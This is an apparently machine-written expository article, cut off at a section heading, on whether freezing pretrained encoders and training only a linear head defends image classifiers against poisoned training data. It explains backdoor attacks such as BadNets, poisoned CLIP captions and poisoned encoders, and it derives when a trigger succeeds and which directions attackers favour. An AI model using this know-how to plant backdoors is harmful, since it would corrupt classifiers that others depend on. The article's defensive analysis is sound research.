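# Frozen pretrained encoders and linear probing as defenses against poisoned training data

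## How training only a head is meant to stop poisoning

Linear probing builds a classifier from a pretrained neural network. The network, called the encoder, feature extractor or backbone, turns each input into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The developer freezes the encoder, so its parameters do not change, and trains only a head, a small classifier that assigns labels to feature vectors. In linear probing, the head is a single linear layer. Most people use the method because it takes little compute. Some researchers have also proposed it as a defense against data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. They argue that the poisoned examples can influence only the head, which is too simple to learn the behavior the attacker wants.

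The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack lowers accuracy overall. A targeted attack changes the prediction for a few inputs of the attacker's choosing. A backdoor attack makes the model assign a label the attacker chose (the target class) to any input that carries a particular pattern (the trigger), while the model handles all other inputs normally. Most work on frozen encoders concerns backdoors, which are hard to notice because accuracy on ordinary test images looks normal. The poisoned examples can be dirty-label, with a visibly wrong label, or clean-label, with a label that looks correct to a person. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, according to NIST, but they suit the common situation in which an attacker can submit images and someone else labels them.

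### One poisoned image, two ways of training

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). An attacker takes photographs of a number of stop signs, adds a yellow square the size of a sticky note to each sign, changes the labels from "stop" to "speed limit", and adds the altered photographs to the training data for a traffic-sign classifier.

If the developer trains the whole network end to end, the training algorithm adjusts every layer to reduce the loss. The loss on an altered image is large because the network's output favors "stop" while the label is "speed limit". Thousands of similar signs are labeled "stop", so only the yellow square distinguishes the relabeled images. The easiest way to fit them is therefore to develop internal units that respond to yellow squares and connect those units to "speed limit". Gu and colleagues found such units in their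 backdoored networks, and some of the units became active only when the sticker was present.

With a frozen encoder, the developer passes the same image through the encoder once and keeps the feature vector. *CanViT* (2026), a paper on vision models, follows the usual practice of training linear probes entirely on feature vectors stored on disk, without loading any images. If the encoder registers the stop sign strongly and the yellow square hardly at all, the stored vector lies among those of ordinary stop signs but has the wrong label. The head is then trained on a few mislabeled points among many correctly labeled ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, compare this to learning from noisy labels, a familiar and much milder problem. At test time, a stop sign with a yellow square produces a stop-sign vector, and the head outputs "stop".

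Even in this ideal case, the wrong labels still influence the head during training and may reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

### Definitions

The notation closely follows *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The encoder $g_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, maps an input $x$ to a feature vector $z = g_\theta(x)$. The head $f_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, maps $z$ to a probability for each class. The classifier $F(x)$ outputs the class with the highest probability in $f_\phi(g_\theta(x))$. In linear probing, the score for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where each class has its own weight vector $w_c$ and constant $b_c$.

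Given labeled data $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, a loss $\ell$ and pretrained encoder parameters $\theta_0$, linear probing solves

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\phi(g_{\theta_0}(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

Only $\phi$ appears under the minimum. In full fine-tuning the developer minimizes the same sum over $\theta$ and $\phi$ together, starting from $\theta_0$.

A small model from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, makes the difference concrete. Let the encoder be a matrix $B$, the head a vector $v$, the prediction $v^\top B x$ and the loss the squared error. For a single example, the gradient that fine-tuning applies to the encoder is

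$$2\,(v^\top B x - y)\, v\, x^\top .$$

In the encoder's update under fine-tuning, the label $y$ appears in the error term, so a falsified label makes the update large, and the factor $x^\top$ copies the image, including the trigger, into the encoder's weights. Linear probing omits this update. The head still receives a gradient, $2(v^\top B_0 x - y)\,B_0 x$, but this depends on the image only through $B_0 x$, which is what the frozen encoder $B_0$ preserves of it. Real encoders are not linear, but labels reach them in the same way under fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues also describe a popular compromise, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Its weakness as a defense is that the fine-tuning step lets labels affect the encoder again.

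A frozen encoder's features suit whatever task its training favored, and the head cannot change them to suit a new one. But the developer has very little to train. The largest encoder in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) has 6.7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it for a million steps on batches of 4,096 images spread over 256 graphics processors. Its feature vectors have 4,096 entries, so a linear head for ten classes has only 40,970 parameters.

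Two numbers measure how well a defense works. Write $T(x)$ for the input $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ for the target class. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[F(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[F(T(x))=t \mid y \neq t].$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class, but some papers count every triggered test image. By that count, a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would score 10 percent on a test set with ten equally common classes, and 50 percent with two. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter flip rate beside the looser count. The flip rate includes an image from another class only if the classifier predicts the target with the trigger but not without it, so it also excludes images that the classifier mistakes for the target class even without the trigger.

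One more quantity recurs in what follows. The trigger shift is the change in the feature vector when the trigger is added:

$$\Delta(x) = g_{\theta}(T(x)) - g_{\theta}(x).$$

For a linear head, the trigger raises the score of the target class relative to the true class $y$ by exactly $(w_t - w_y)\cdot\Delta(x)$. The attack on image $x$ can succeed only if this number exceeds the true class's lead over the target class without the trigger.

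### Encoders trained without labels

The defense usually relies on self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder on data without class labels. In the well-known method SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the training program takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The encoder, followed by a small extra network that the developer discards after training, turns each view into a vector. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image the loss is

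$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $z$ here denotes the extra network's output, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other $2N-1$ views in the batch. The loss falls when two views of one image move together and views of different images move apart. To do well, the encoder has to keep what survives cropping and recoloring, such as the shape of a sign, and can drop the rest. Other methods use different losses, and some have no explicit comparison between different images, but they share the absence of class labels.

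### The argument and its premises

Put as an argument, the defense rests on three premises:

- **Label premise:** the attacker's labels played no part in training the encoder.
- **Feature premise:** the encoder's features carry little of the trigger.
- **Head premise:** a simple head cannot build a trigger detector of its own.

These premises are not equally important. If the trigger shift were exactly zero, then $f_\phi(g_\theta(T(x))) = f_\phi(g_\theta(x))$ would hold for every head, however large and however badly poisoned, and no behavior could depend on the trigger. The feature premise in that strict form would therefore be enough by itself. The label premise is mainly a reason to believe the feature premise, and the head premise is a backup for the realistic case in which the shift is small but not zero.

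The label premise is easy to secure when a developer deletes the labels and trains the encoder on the images alone. It fails when the encoder learns from another kind of supervision that an attacker can falsify. The most important examples are OpenAI's CLIP and its many successors, which learn by matching images to their captions. A caption provides much of the information that a label would. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes how an attacker can alter both the image and the caption, or add the trigger to images whose captions already mention the target and leave the text alone. These captioned images come from the open web, where anyone can publish them, and *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) considers attacks on training sets of this kind.

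Poisoning can also work without labels. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack in which the attacker pastes a patch onto images of only one category and releases them unlabeled. Because the patch always appears with that category, an encoder can learn the association from pixels. A head that the developer later trains on clean, correctly labeled images can inherit this association. The defense may therefore fail even when the labels are correct, because the attacker has corrupted the features that the head uses.

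Whether the feature premise holds depends a good deal on the views used in training. Huang and colleagues argue that strong alterations damage the trigger pattern and so make it unlearnable. This is plausible when a crop removes the patch from one view and leaves it in the other, because the encoder then lowers its loss by ignoring the patch. But when both views keep the patch, the encoder can lower its loss by using it. Saha and colleagues hypothesize that a rigid patch, which looks nearly the same in both views, makes the views easy to match, so that training produces a good patch detector as a by-product. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) attributes the failure of some invisible triggers to their resemblance to the alterations used in training. An encoder that learns to disregard small changes of color and texture disregards those triggers too. Presumably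 this does not protect against triggers unlike any of the alterations, which an attacker is free to design. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) suggests that invariance itself may contribute to the weakness, by drawing triggered images and target-class images together in feature space.

The feature premise can also fail for an encoder that never saw the trigger in training, because a trigger such as a yellow square is a visible object. Siméoni and colleagues set out to produce features that serve many tasks without further training and capture fine local detail as well as the overall subject of the picture. Such an encoder is likely to register a yellow square, and the better it is as a general tool, the less plausible it is that a visible trigger leaves no trace in its output. The premise requires only that the trace be small, but how small depends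 on the head and on the number of poisoned examples.

A linear head can only weight and add the features it receives, so it cannot combine raw pixels into a new detector for yellow squares. But this limit does not protect the head if some direction in feature space already tracks the trigger. The head then only has to put weight on that direction, and training on poisoned labels pushes it to do so. Simple models are not immune in general, as the title of *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) indicates.

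Some heads are more complex than a linear probe. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) uses a frozen DINOv3 encoder under a multilayer head with about 2.1 million trainable parameters. "Only the head was trained" describes both this design and a linear probe, but a head of this size can form combinations of features that a linear layer cannot.

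### Where the encoder comes from, and what the attacker controls

A developer can obtain a frozen encoder in three ways, and each puts trust in a different place.

| Source of the encoder | What the developer has to trust | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| In-house, on the suspect images with labels removed | That self-supervised learning resists poisoned images | Triggered images are in the encoder's training data |
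| In-house, on separate data | That the separate data are clean | The features may still register the trigger, or may suit the task badly |
| Third-party, downloaded | The provider, the provider's data and the download itself | The developer can seldom check any of these |

The decoupling-based defense that Huang and colleagues proposed trains the encoder in-house on the suspect images, so it needs no outside data. Training on separate trusted data would be safer, but a developer who had plenty of it might not need the suspect set. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) observes that the expense of training large vision encoders pushes most users toward third-party ones of uncertain provenance. Users have limited means of checking even an openly documented encoder. For example, Siméoni and colleagues drew DINOv3's web images from a pool of about 17 billion taken from public Instagram posts. Platform moderation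 had already screened the pool for harmful content, but that is different from screening it for triggers.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish attackers who poison the dataset, the encoder, or both. The three premises address the first kind, who controls some of the labeled examples on which the developer trains the head. Zhang and colleagues also assume that this attacker does not know which encoder the developer will use. That assumption is reasonable for a private encoder but doubtful for a well-known public one, which an attacker can download and study.

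A poisoned encoder has a backdoor in its parameters before the developer begins. A dishonest provider may have put it there, or someone may have altered a clean encoder and uploaded the result, or planted images in the provider's training data. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) says the attacker wants the altered encoder to give nearly the same vector as a clean one for ordinary inputs, but to move any input with the trigger into the region of the target class. Heads trained on clean labels can then inherit the backdoor, as in *BadEncoder* (2021). Freezing the encoder does not help and may do harm, because it preserves whatever the parameters contain. One bad encoder can also affect many classifiers, which is why Gong (2023), in *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*, calls it a single point of failure.

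When the attacker poisons both the encoder and the labeled data, the same trigger can appear in each, and cleaning only one may leave the backdoor working. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an extreme case that could arise when one dishonest supplier provides both the model and the data. It is less unusual when developers train the encoder in-house on the suspect images. They use the same poisoned images to train the encoder and then the head, so an attacker who controls only the dataset affects both.

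### What would count as evidence

Mathematical analysis can show when a linear head is able to learn a trigger, but its assumptions may not hold for real features. Experiments with existing attacks measure what happens for particular encoders, datasets and triggers, but a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who knows about it. Attacks designed for a specific defense are a harder test, and NIST recounts how researchers used them to circumvent 13 defenses against manipulated test inputs. A certified bound covers every attack within a stated limit. The certified poisoning size of a prediction, for example, is the number of training examples that anyone could change, in any way, without altering the prediction. A bound that treats the features as fixed assumes that the encoder is trustworthy. Incidents and scans of public encoders provide evidence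 about that assumption, though a scan may miss a well-hidden backdoor.

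## Theory: when a linear head can learn a trigger

A linear head can learn a backdoor when the trigger moves feature vectors far in some direction relative to how much ordinary feature vectors vary in it. If ordinary vectors vary a lot in that direction, any weight on it adds noise to the scores of clean inputs, so training keeps the weight low. If they hardly vary, the weight adds almost no noise, so training can raise it to fit the trigger.

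### A worked example

Suppose a frozen encoder outputs two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, where $z_1$ determines the true class and $z_2$ is unrelated to it. For every image, the trigger raises $z_2$ by $s$ and leaves $z_1$ unchanged, so the trigger shift is $\Delta = (0, s)$. The attacker adds triggered negatives labeled "positive" until they make up a fraction $p$ of the data.

| Group | Share of the data | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Label $y$ |
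|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean positives | $(1-p)/2$ | $+1$ | noise | $+1$ |
| Clean negatives | $(1-p)/2$ | $-1$ | noise | $-1$ |
| Poisoned examples | $p$ | $-1$ | $s$ + noise | $+1$ |

The noise has mean zero and standard deviation $s_0$. The head computes $f(z) = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$ and predicts "positive" when $f(z) > 0$. Least squares sets $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ to minimize the average of $(f(z)-y)^2$, and the data set is large enough that averages equal expectations.

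Start by fitting the labels from $z_1$ alone. Because $z_1$ takes only two values, the best fit is the average label at each value. At $z_1=+1$ that average is $+1$. At $z_1=-1$ the poisoned examples make up a share

$$a = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

so the average label is $a - (1-a) = 2a-1$. This fit leaves an error of $2(1-a)$ on each poisoned example, $-2a$ on each clean negative and zero on each clean positive.

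Next, we subtract from $z_2$ its average given $z_1$, which is $0$ at $z_1=+1$ and $as$ at $z_1=-1$. This leaves $(1-a)s$ plus noise for a poisoned example, $-as$ plus noise for a clean negative, and noise alone for a clean positive.

By a standard result in regression, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, $w_2$ equals the covariance of these two remainders divided by the variance of the second. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, used the same identity to predict how a small square in the corner of handwritten digits would change a linear model's weights, and the prediction matched retraining almost perfectly. Here a share $(1+p)/2$ of the data lies at $z_1=-1$, so the covariance is

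$$\tfrac{1+p}{2}\big[a\cdot 2(1-a)\cdot(1-a)s + (1-a)\cdot 2a\cdot as\big] = (1+p)\,a(1-a)\,s = 2p(1-a)s,$$

and the variance is $s_0^2 + \tfrac{1+p}{2}a(1-a)s^2 = s_0^2 + p(1-a)s^2$. Hence

$$w_2 = \frac{2p(1-a)\,s}{s_0^2 + p(1-a)\,s^2}.$$

An average triggered negative sits at $(-1, s)$ and gets the score $2a-1 + w_2(1-a)s$. The head calls it positive when $w_2(1-a)s > 1-2a$. Substituting $w_2$ and multiplying out gives

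$$2p(1-a)^2s^2 > (1-2a)\big(s_0^2 + p(1-a)s^2\big).$$

Since $2(1-a)-(1-2a)=1$, the terms in $s^2$ collapse, leaving

$$\left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^2 > \frac{1-2a}{p(1-a)} = \frac{1-3p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Let $r = s/s_0$ be the relative shift and $r_*$ the square root of the right-hand side. At $r=r_*$ the average triggered negative lies on the boundary, so half of the triggered negatives flip. If the noise is normal, the same algebra gives an attack success rate of $\Phi\big((r^2-r_*^2)/(2r)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

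| Poisoned share of the data | Half of triggered negatives flip at | 90 percent flip at |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $s = 4.2\,s_0$ | $s = 5.7\,s_0$ |
| 1% | $s = 9.9\,s_0$ | $s = 11.3\,s_0$ |
| 0.1% | $s = 31.6\,s_0$ | $s = 32.9\,s_0$ |

The trigger goes abruptly from harmless to nearly always successful, and measuring clean accuracy does not reveal the change. At the 5 percent threshold, the head misclassifies a clean negative only if noise alone raises $z_2$ by more than $4.2\,s_0$, which happens about once in 85,000 draws.

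With no noise, $s_0=0$ and the formula gives $w_2 = 2/s$. The head becomes $f(z) = z_1 + (2/s)z_2$, which fits every label exactly, including the poisoned ones. The head can then learn the trigger from any nonzero shift and any nonzero share of poison, because it can compensate for a tiny shift with a large weight. In this example, only the natural variation of the features protects the head.

The example puts the trigger on its own axis, an assumption that has only indirect support for a clean encoder. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) cites earlier findings that the shift in backdoored networks tends to be orthogonal to clean features, but those networks, unlike a clean encoder, had learned their triggers.

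### Small shifts add up

Real encoders output thousands of features, and a trigger may shift many of them slightly. A linear head can add these small shifts together. If the shift vector $\Delta$ does not overlap with the difference between the classes, its length in units of the natural spread, $\sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$, replaces $s/s_0$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features within a class.

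A trigger that shifts each feature only slightly can still be learnable, because the small shifts combine. If it moves each of 4,096 independent features by a fifth of that feature's standard deviation, the combined shift has length $0.2\times\sqrt{4096} = 12.8$, well above the 9.9 at which poisoning 1 percent of the data succeeds in the example. The trigger's effect therefore has to be measured over the whole feature vector. The calculation favors the attacker by assuming that the trigger shifts every image's features in the same way and that there is enough data to estimate all the weights.

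The attacker can also succeed without poison if the shift already points toward the target class. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculated that a classifier trained on clean data then misclassifies triggered inputs at a rate that approaches one as the trigger grows. They do not count this as a backdoor, since nothing in the training caused it, but these misclassifications would still raise a measured attack success rate.

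### Trigger strength and direction

For rare poison, the threshold in the example is close to $p(s/s_0)^2 > 1$. A hundred times fewer poisoned examples therefore require a shift ten times larger. The same product appears in a quite different model from Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*. They studied ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, on pure noise with arbitrary labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The number of features and the number of examples grow together in a fixed ratio. With fewer features than examples and a vanishing penalty, the average output on a triggered input tends to

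$$\frac{2\alpha^2\theta}{1+\alpha^2\theta},$$

where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength in units of the noise and $\theta$ the poisoned share. In the worked example, $w_2 s$ takes the same form when $p$ is small. To flip a clean negative, which starts at a score of $-1$, this rise must exceed 1, and it does so exactly when $\alpha^2\theta > 1$.

Granziol and Flynn also tested a linear classifier on the raw pixels of handwritten digits. They put a two-by-two-pixel cross in the corner of 10 percent of the images of digits other than zero and relabeled those images as zeros. Adding the cross made the poisoned model classify as zeros about 80 percent of the digits that both it and the clean model normally got right, while test accuracy fell only from 88.2 to 87.8 percent. The corner pixels of digit images are almost always blank, so their natural spread is close to zero.

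An attacker might try to evade the threshold by training with a conspicuous trigger and using a fainter one later. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that this stops helping once the training trigger is too strong. Their model has two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, a regularized linear classifier and a number of features proportional to the number of examples. The trigger direction is nearly orthogonal to the difference between the class means. They held the test trigger fixed and varied the strength of the training trigger. For squared loss, they proved that the head's weight along the trigger rises, peaks at a finite training strength and then falls. For a wider group of losses, including the logistic loss, they proved that the weight eventually decays to zero as the training trigger gets stronger.

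The reason is visible in the formula for $w_2$. When the training trigger is very strong, a small weight already fits the poisoned labels, and a small weight does little for a faint trigger at test time. If the attacker trains with shift $s$, the smallest test shift that flips an average negative in the worked example is

$$\tfrac12\left(s + \frac{r_*^2 s_0^2}{s}\right),$$

which is never less than $r_* s_0$. At 5 percent poison, training with a shift of $10\,s_0$ raises the required test shift from 4.2 to $5.9\,s_0$. An attacker who overdoes the training patch only makes the task harder.

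Flynn and colleagues also proved, again for squared loss, that the best direction for the trigger is the one in which the data vary least. They found the same in numerical tests with logistic loss and with a ResNet-18, a standard image network. Seddik and Seddik say the opposite in their discussion, that directions of large variance are easier for the attacker to exploit, but their own formula divides by the variance and so supports Flynn and colleagues' result. The worrying features for a defender are therefore those that stay almost constant on ordinary images and change when a patch appears.

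### Frozen and learned features

None of this shows that freezing an encoder is useless. Seddik and Seddik compared models that do and do not learn features, and found that learning makes the attack cheaper. Their model is a single neuron,

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

The linear term gives every input coordinate a weight. The squared term is a feature that responds to the direction $u$, with strength $\beta$. The data are two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. The attacker adds a trigger to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and relabels those examples. The analysis uses squared loss and unlimited data, and its main laws also assume that the trigger is uncorrelated with the difference between the classes.

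Without the squared term, the model is a linear classifier, and the trigger strength required for a given success rate scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$, just as in the worked example. If the classes lie very far apart, Seddik and Seddik's exact weights also give the same threshold, with $p=\pi/2$ and $a=2p$. Here $a$ differs slightly because their attacker relabels existing examples instead of adding new ones.

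If training also adapts $u$, the poisoned examples pull it toward the trigger, and the squared term becomes a trigger detector. A trigger of strength $A$, in units of the noise, produces a feature value of about $A^2$, and least squares sets $\beta$ in proportion to $\pi A^2$. Their product grows as $\pi A^4$, compared with $\pi A^2$ for the linear model, so the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. If a clean model separates the classes with 93 percent accuracy and 1 percent of one class is poisoned, the formulas for rare poison imply that 90 percent attack success requires a strength of about 25 noise units without feature learning and about 6 with it.

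Seddik and Seddik assume that feature learning finds the ideal direction. When they let gradient descent choose $u$, its overlap with that direction was about 0.6 to 0.95, which is enough for the advantage to persist.

If $u$ is frozen at random in $d$ dimensions, its overlap with the trigger is typically $1/\sqrt d$ of the maximum, or one sixty-fourth when $d = 4{,}096$. The strength $\beta$ is proportional to this overlap, so the feature barely responds to the trigger, and least squares gives it almost no weight as a detector.

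The linear term still responds to the trigger because $w$ acts on the whole input. Freezing the feature puts the attacker under the more demanding of the two laws but does not stop the attack. On data modeled on CIFAR-10 images of ships and birds, with 1 percent of one class poisoned and a trigger strength of 5, the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time with feature learning and 42 percent without. At 5 percent poison, it succeeded almost always both ways. The linear model was also less accurate on clean data (about 66 percent, against 71 percent with feature learning), so the two models differ in more than their resistance to poison.

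The result for partial overlap is more relevant to pretrained encoders. The frozen feature becomes the easier route for the attacker once its overlap with the trigger exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of the maximum, where $\pi$ is the fraction of the class that is poisoned. This threshold is 0.32 when the attacker poisons 1 percent of the class and 0.1 at 0.01 percent. A random feature in high dimension falls far below both values, but a pretrained feature that happens to respond to bright squares may not.

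### When one example is enough

A single poisoned example can suffice if the attacker can make its feature vector long enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves this for a linear classifier without an intercept, trained with the hinge loss used in support vector machines:

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot z_i).$$

In the simplest case, every clean vector has a component of zero along some direction. The attacker places one example of length $L$ in that direction with the label $+1$. The weight $v$ along the direction affects only this example, so training chooses $v$ to minimize $\tfrac12 v^2 + C\max(0, 1-vL)$, where a larger $C$ means weaker regularization. As long as the example's score $vL$ is below 1, the best weight is $v=CL$, which gives a score of $CL^2$. The score reaches 1 once $L$ is at least $1/\sqrt C$. At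 test time the attacker can outweigh any input's ordinary score by adding a large enough multiple of the same vector. The head's predictions on clean inputs do not change.

This is the noiseless case of the worked example with a penalty added. The penalty is what sets a minimum length.

If clean data do use the direction, the attacker needs to know only the number of examples $n$, the length $R$ of the longest clean example, the constant $C$ and a bound on the model's outputs. The attacker draws a direction at random. In high dimension, it is likely to be nearly orthogonal to every clean example, with a cosine of at most some small $\tau$. The proof then requires a vector longer than about $n\tau R$. For 10,000 examples with 4,096 features, $\tau$ is about 0.07, so this length is about 700 times that of the longest clean example.

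Much shorter poisons worked in the paper's experiments on raw pixels and tabular data. On CIFAR-10 the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the test-time patch was about four times that length. Neither was designed to evade a filter.

The theorem for neural networks covers fully connected ReLU networks, which set negative internal values to zero. It assumes wide layers without bias terms, random initial weights that training changes only slightly, and continuous-time gradient descent on squared loss. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the attacker can enlarge the patch until it dominates the rest of the input. A multilayer head on a frozen encoder might nearly meet these conditions, but most such heads have biases.

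The one-example result is harder to apply to linear probing because an attacker submits images and cannot choose feature vectors directly. If the encoder normalizes its output, no image can produce a vector hundreds of times longer than usual. The attacker would have to find an image whose vector lies in a little-used direction, which is much easier for someone who knows the encoder.

### Regularization

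Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which suppresses the backdoor in the worked example. A penalty $\lambda w_2^2$ on the trigger weight replaces $s_0^2$ with $s_0^2+\lambda$ in the threshold, so it acts like extra noise. If $s_0 = 0.1$, setting $\lambda = 0.03$ doubles the shift the attacker needs. The penalty matters most in low-noise directions, where the attacker would otherwise have the greatest advantage.

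An ordinary ridge penalty, however, shrinks every weight, including $w_1$, on which the true class's lead depends, so it can either weaken or strengthen the attack. Granziol and Flynn proved that a stronger penalty reduces the average push that the trigger gives to the output. Yet at settings resembling the handwritten-digit data, with about 1 percent poison, a stronger penalty tended to increase the attack's success, because success depends on the average push relative to the random spread of the output, and the spread shrank faster. They also found that the share of poisoned data mattered far more than the penalty.

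Granziol obtained a result more favorable to the defender for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities between examples. If $m$ of $n$ training examples are poisoned and nearly identical, they change the score of a triggered input by

$$k_0\,\frac{m}{n\lambda + k_\zeta m},$$

where $k_\zeta$ is a poisoned example's similarity to itself and $k_0$ its similarity to the triggered input. For a linear head, similarity is the dot product of feature vectors. The effect reaches half its maximum when $m/n = \lambda/k_\zeta$, so doubling the penalty doubles the share of poison required for that effect.

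The formula assumes that the poisoned examples almost coincide in feature space and that clean examples have negligible influence there. Granziol supported the first assumption with a network that had been trained on the poisoned data and had pulled triggered images of every class close to the target class. A frozen encoder has not been trained on the poisoned data. Stop signs photographed on different streets remain different after someone adds the same yellow square to each, so the first assumption is less safe for linear probing.

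Granziol also analyzed a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the input, and proved that it reduces the model's capacity to fit any data, poisoned or clean. In networks trained end to end on small images with 2 percent poison, raising this penalty tenfold cut attack success from 82 to 7 percent and accuracy from 81 to 75 percent. Training five times longer with the higher penalty raised accuracy to 79 percent, but attack success rose to 71 percent. For a linear model, the penalty is equivalent to a stronger ridge penalty, so it adds no new defense when applied to the features of a frozen encoder.

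### What the theory leaves out

All of these results take the relative shift as given. They describe what happens if a trigger moves the features by four or ten standard deviations, but not how far a yellow square moves a particular encoder's output. A random feature in high dimension is almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to any trigger chosen in advance, but pretrained features are not random. A general-purpose encoder is likely to respond to visible patches, textures and printed words, and one trained on captions is especially likely to respond to text, since captions often repeat words in the picture. The shift from such triggers may therefore be large before the attacker poisons any data.

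The shift also probably varies from image to image. A square on a plain wall may change the features more than one on a crowded street, which makes the trigger harder for a linear head to use. Feature distributions are also not exactly Gaussian, and most linear probes use logistic loss, for which fewer of the exact formulas hold. When there are more features than training examples, the head can fit each poisoned example using what is unique to it, without relying on what the triggered images share.

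A developer can measure the shift for a known trigger by adding it to clean images and comparing the feature vectors. This gives no assurance about triggers the developer has not thought of.

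## Experiments with encoders trained in-house on the poisoned images

The use of frozen encoders against backdoors dates to the decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD), which Huang and colleagues published in 2022. They assume that the attacker can alter the training data in any way but cannot interfere with training, and that the developer has only the suspect images to train on.

The idea came from looking at feature vectors. Huang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and trained a ResNet-18 on it with ordinary supervised training. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the triggered images formed their own cluster. When they trained the same network with SimCLR, which uses no labels, the triggered images lay among ordinary images of their true class. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation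 learning* (2022) offers the explanation that a trigger usually changes an image very little, so an encoder that never sees the false label should give the image similar features with or without the trigger.

The plot is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows which images are near each other overall, whereas a linear head can pick out the triggered images if they differ in just one direction. A small change to an image's pixels can also change its features a lot.

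### The three stages of DBD

In the first stage, the developer deletes the labels and trains the encoder with SimCLR for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. In the second, the developer freezes the encoder and trains the head for ten epochs on all the images with their suspect labels. DBD uses symmetric cross-entropy loss here, which was developed for noisy labels and widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean examples.

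The third stage unfreezes the encoder. The developer ranks all training examples by their loss, keeps the labels of the half with the lowest loss and discards the other labels. The developer then trains the whole network on both halves with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that guesses labels for unlabeled images. On CIFAR-10 this takes 190 epochs, and the developer repeats the ranking after each one.

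The finished classifier is therefore not a linear probe, and the frozen stage serves mainly as a filter. In Huang and colleagues' tests, each dirty-label attack put 2,500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, but the 25,000 examples that kept their labels included only 8 poisoned images under BadNets, 6 under Blended and 38 under WaNet.

The full defense kept attack success below 2 percent in all their main tests. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it caused essentially no loss of accuracy. It also withstood one attack that they optimized against a similar encoder.

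### Stopping after the frozen stage

The experiment most relevant to linear probing is an ablation in which Huang and colleagues left out parts of DBD. They used four attacks on CIFAR-10. BadNets adds a two-by-two-pixel square, Blended overlays a faint Hello Kitty picture, and WaNet bends the image slightly. The label-consistent attack, which is clean-label, distorts images of the target class to make them hard for a network to recognize, and then adds the square. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in percent.

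| Attack | No defense | DBD with a supervised encoder | Frozen SimCLR encoder, ordinary loss | Frozen SimCLR encoder, symmetric loss | Full DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.92 / 100 | 93.66 / 100 | 82.25 / 5.20 | 82.34 / 5.12 | 92.41 / 0.96 |
| Blended | 94.14 / 98.25 | 93.47 / 99.93 | 81.85 / 12.19 | 82.30 / 6.24 | 92.18 / 1.73 |
| Label-consistent | 94.82 / 99.19 | 90.70 / 98.50 | 82.08 / 5.87 | 81.81 / 5.43 | 91.45 / 0.34 |
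| WaNet | 94.29 / 98.64 | 81.91 / 98.40 | 80.29 / 9.48 | 81.15 / 7.08 | 91.20 / 0.39 |

Plain linear probing, shown in the column with the frozen SimCLR encoder and ordinary loss, reduced attack success from nearly 100 percent to between 5 and 12 percent.

Huang and colleagues tested a variant of DBD that trained the encoder with supervision on the poisoned labels and left the rest of the method unchanged. They still froze the encoder while they trained the head, but the backdoor survived every time, as the label premise predicts.

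The ablation does not include a SimCLR encoder with ordinary fine-tuning on all the labels, so it cannot show how much freezing adds once the encoder has been trained without labels.

### How much of the 5 percent is a backdoor?

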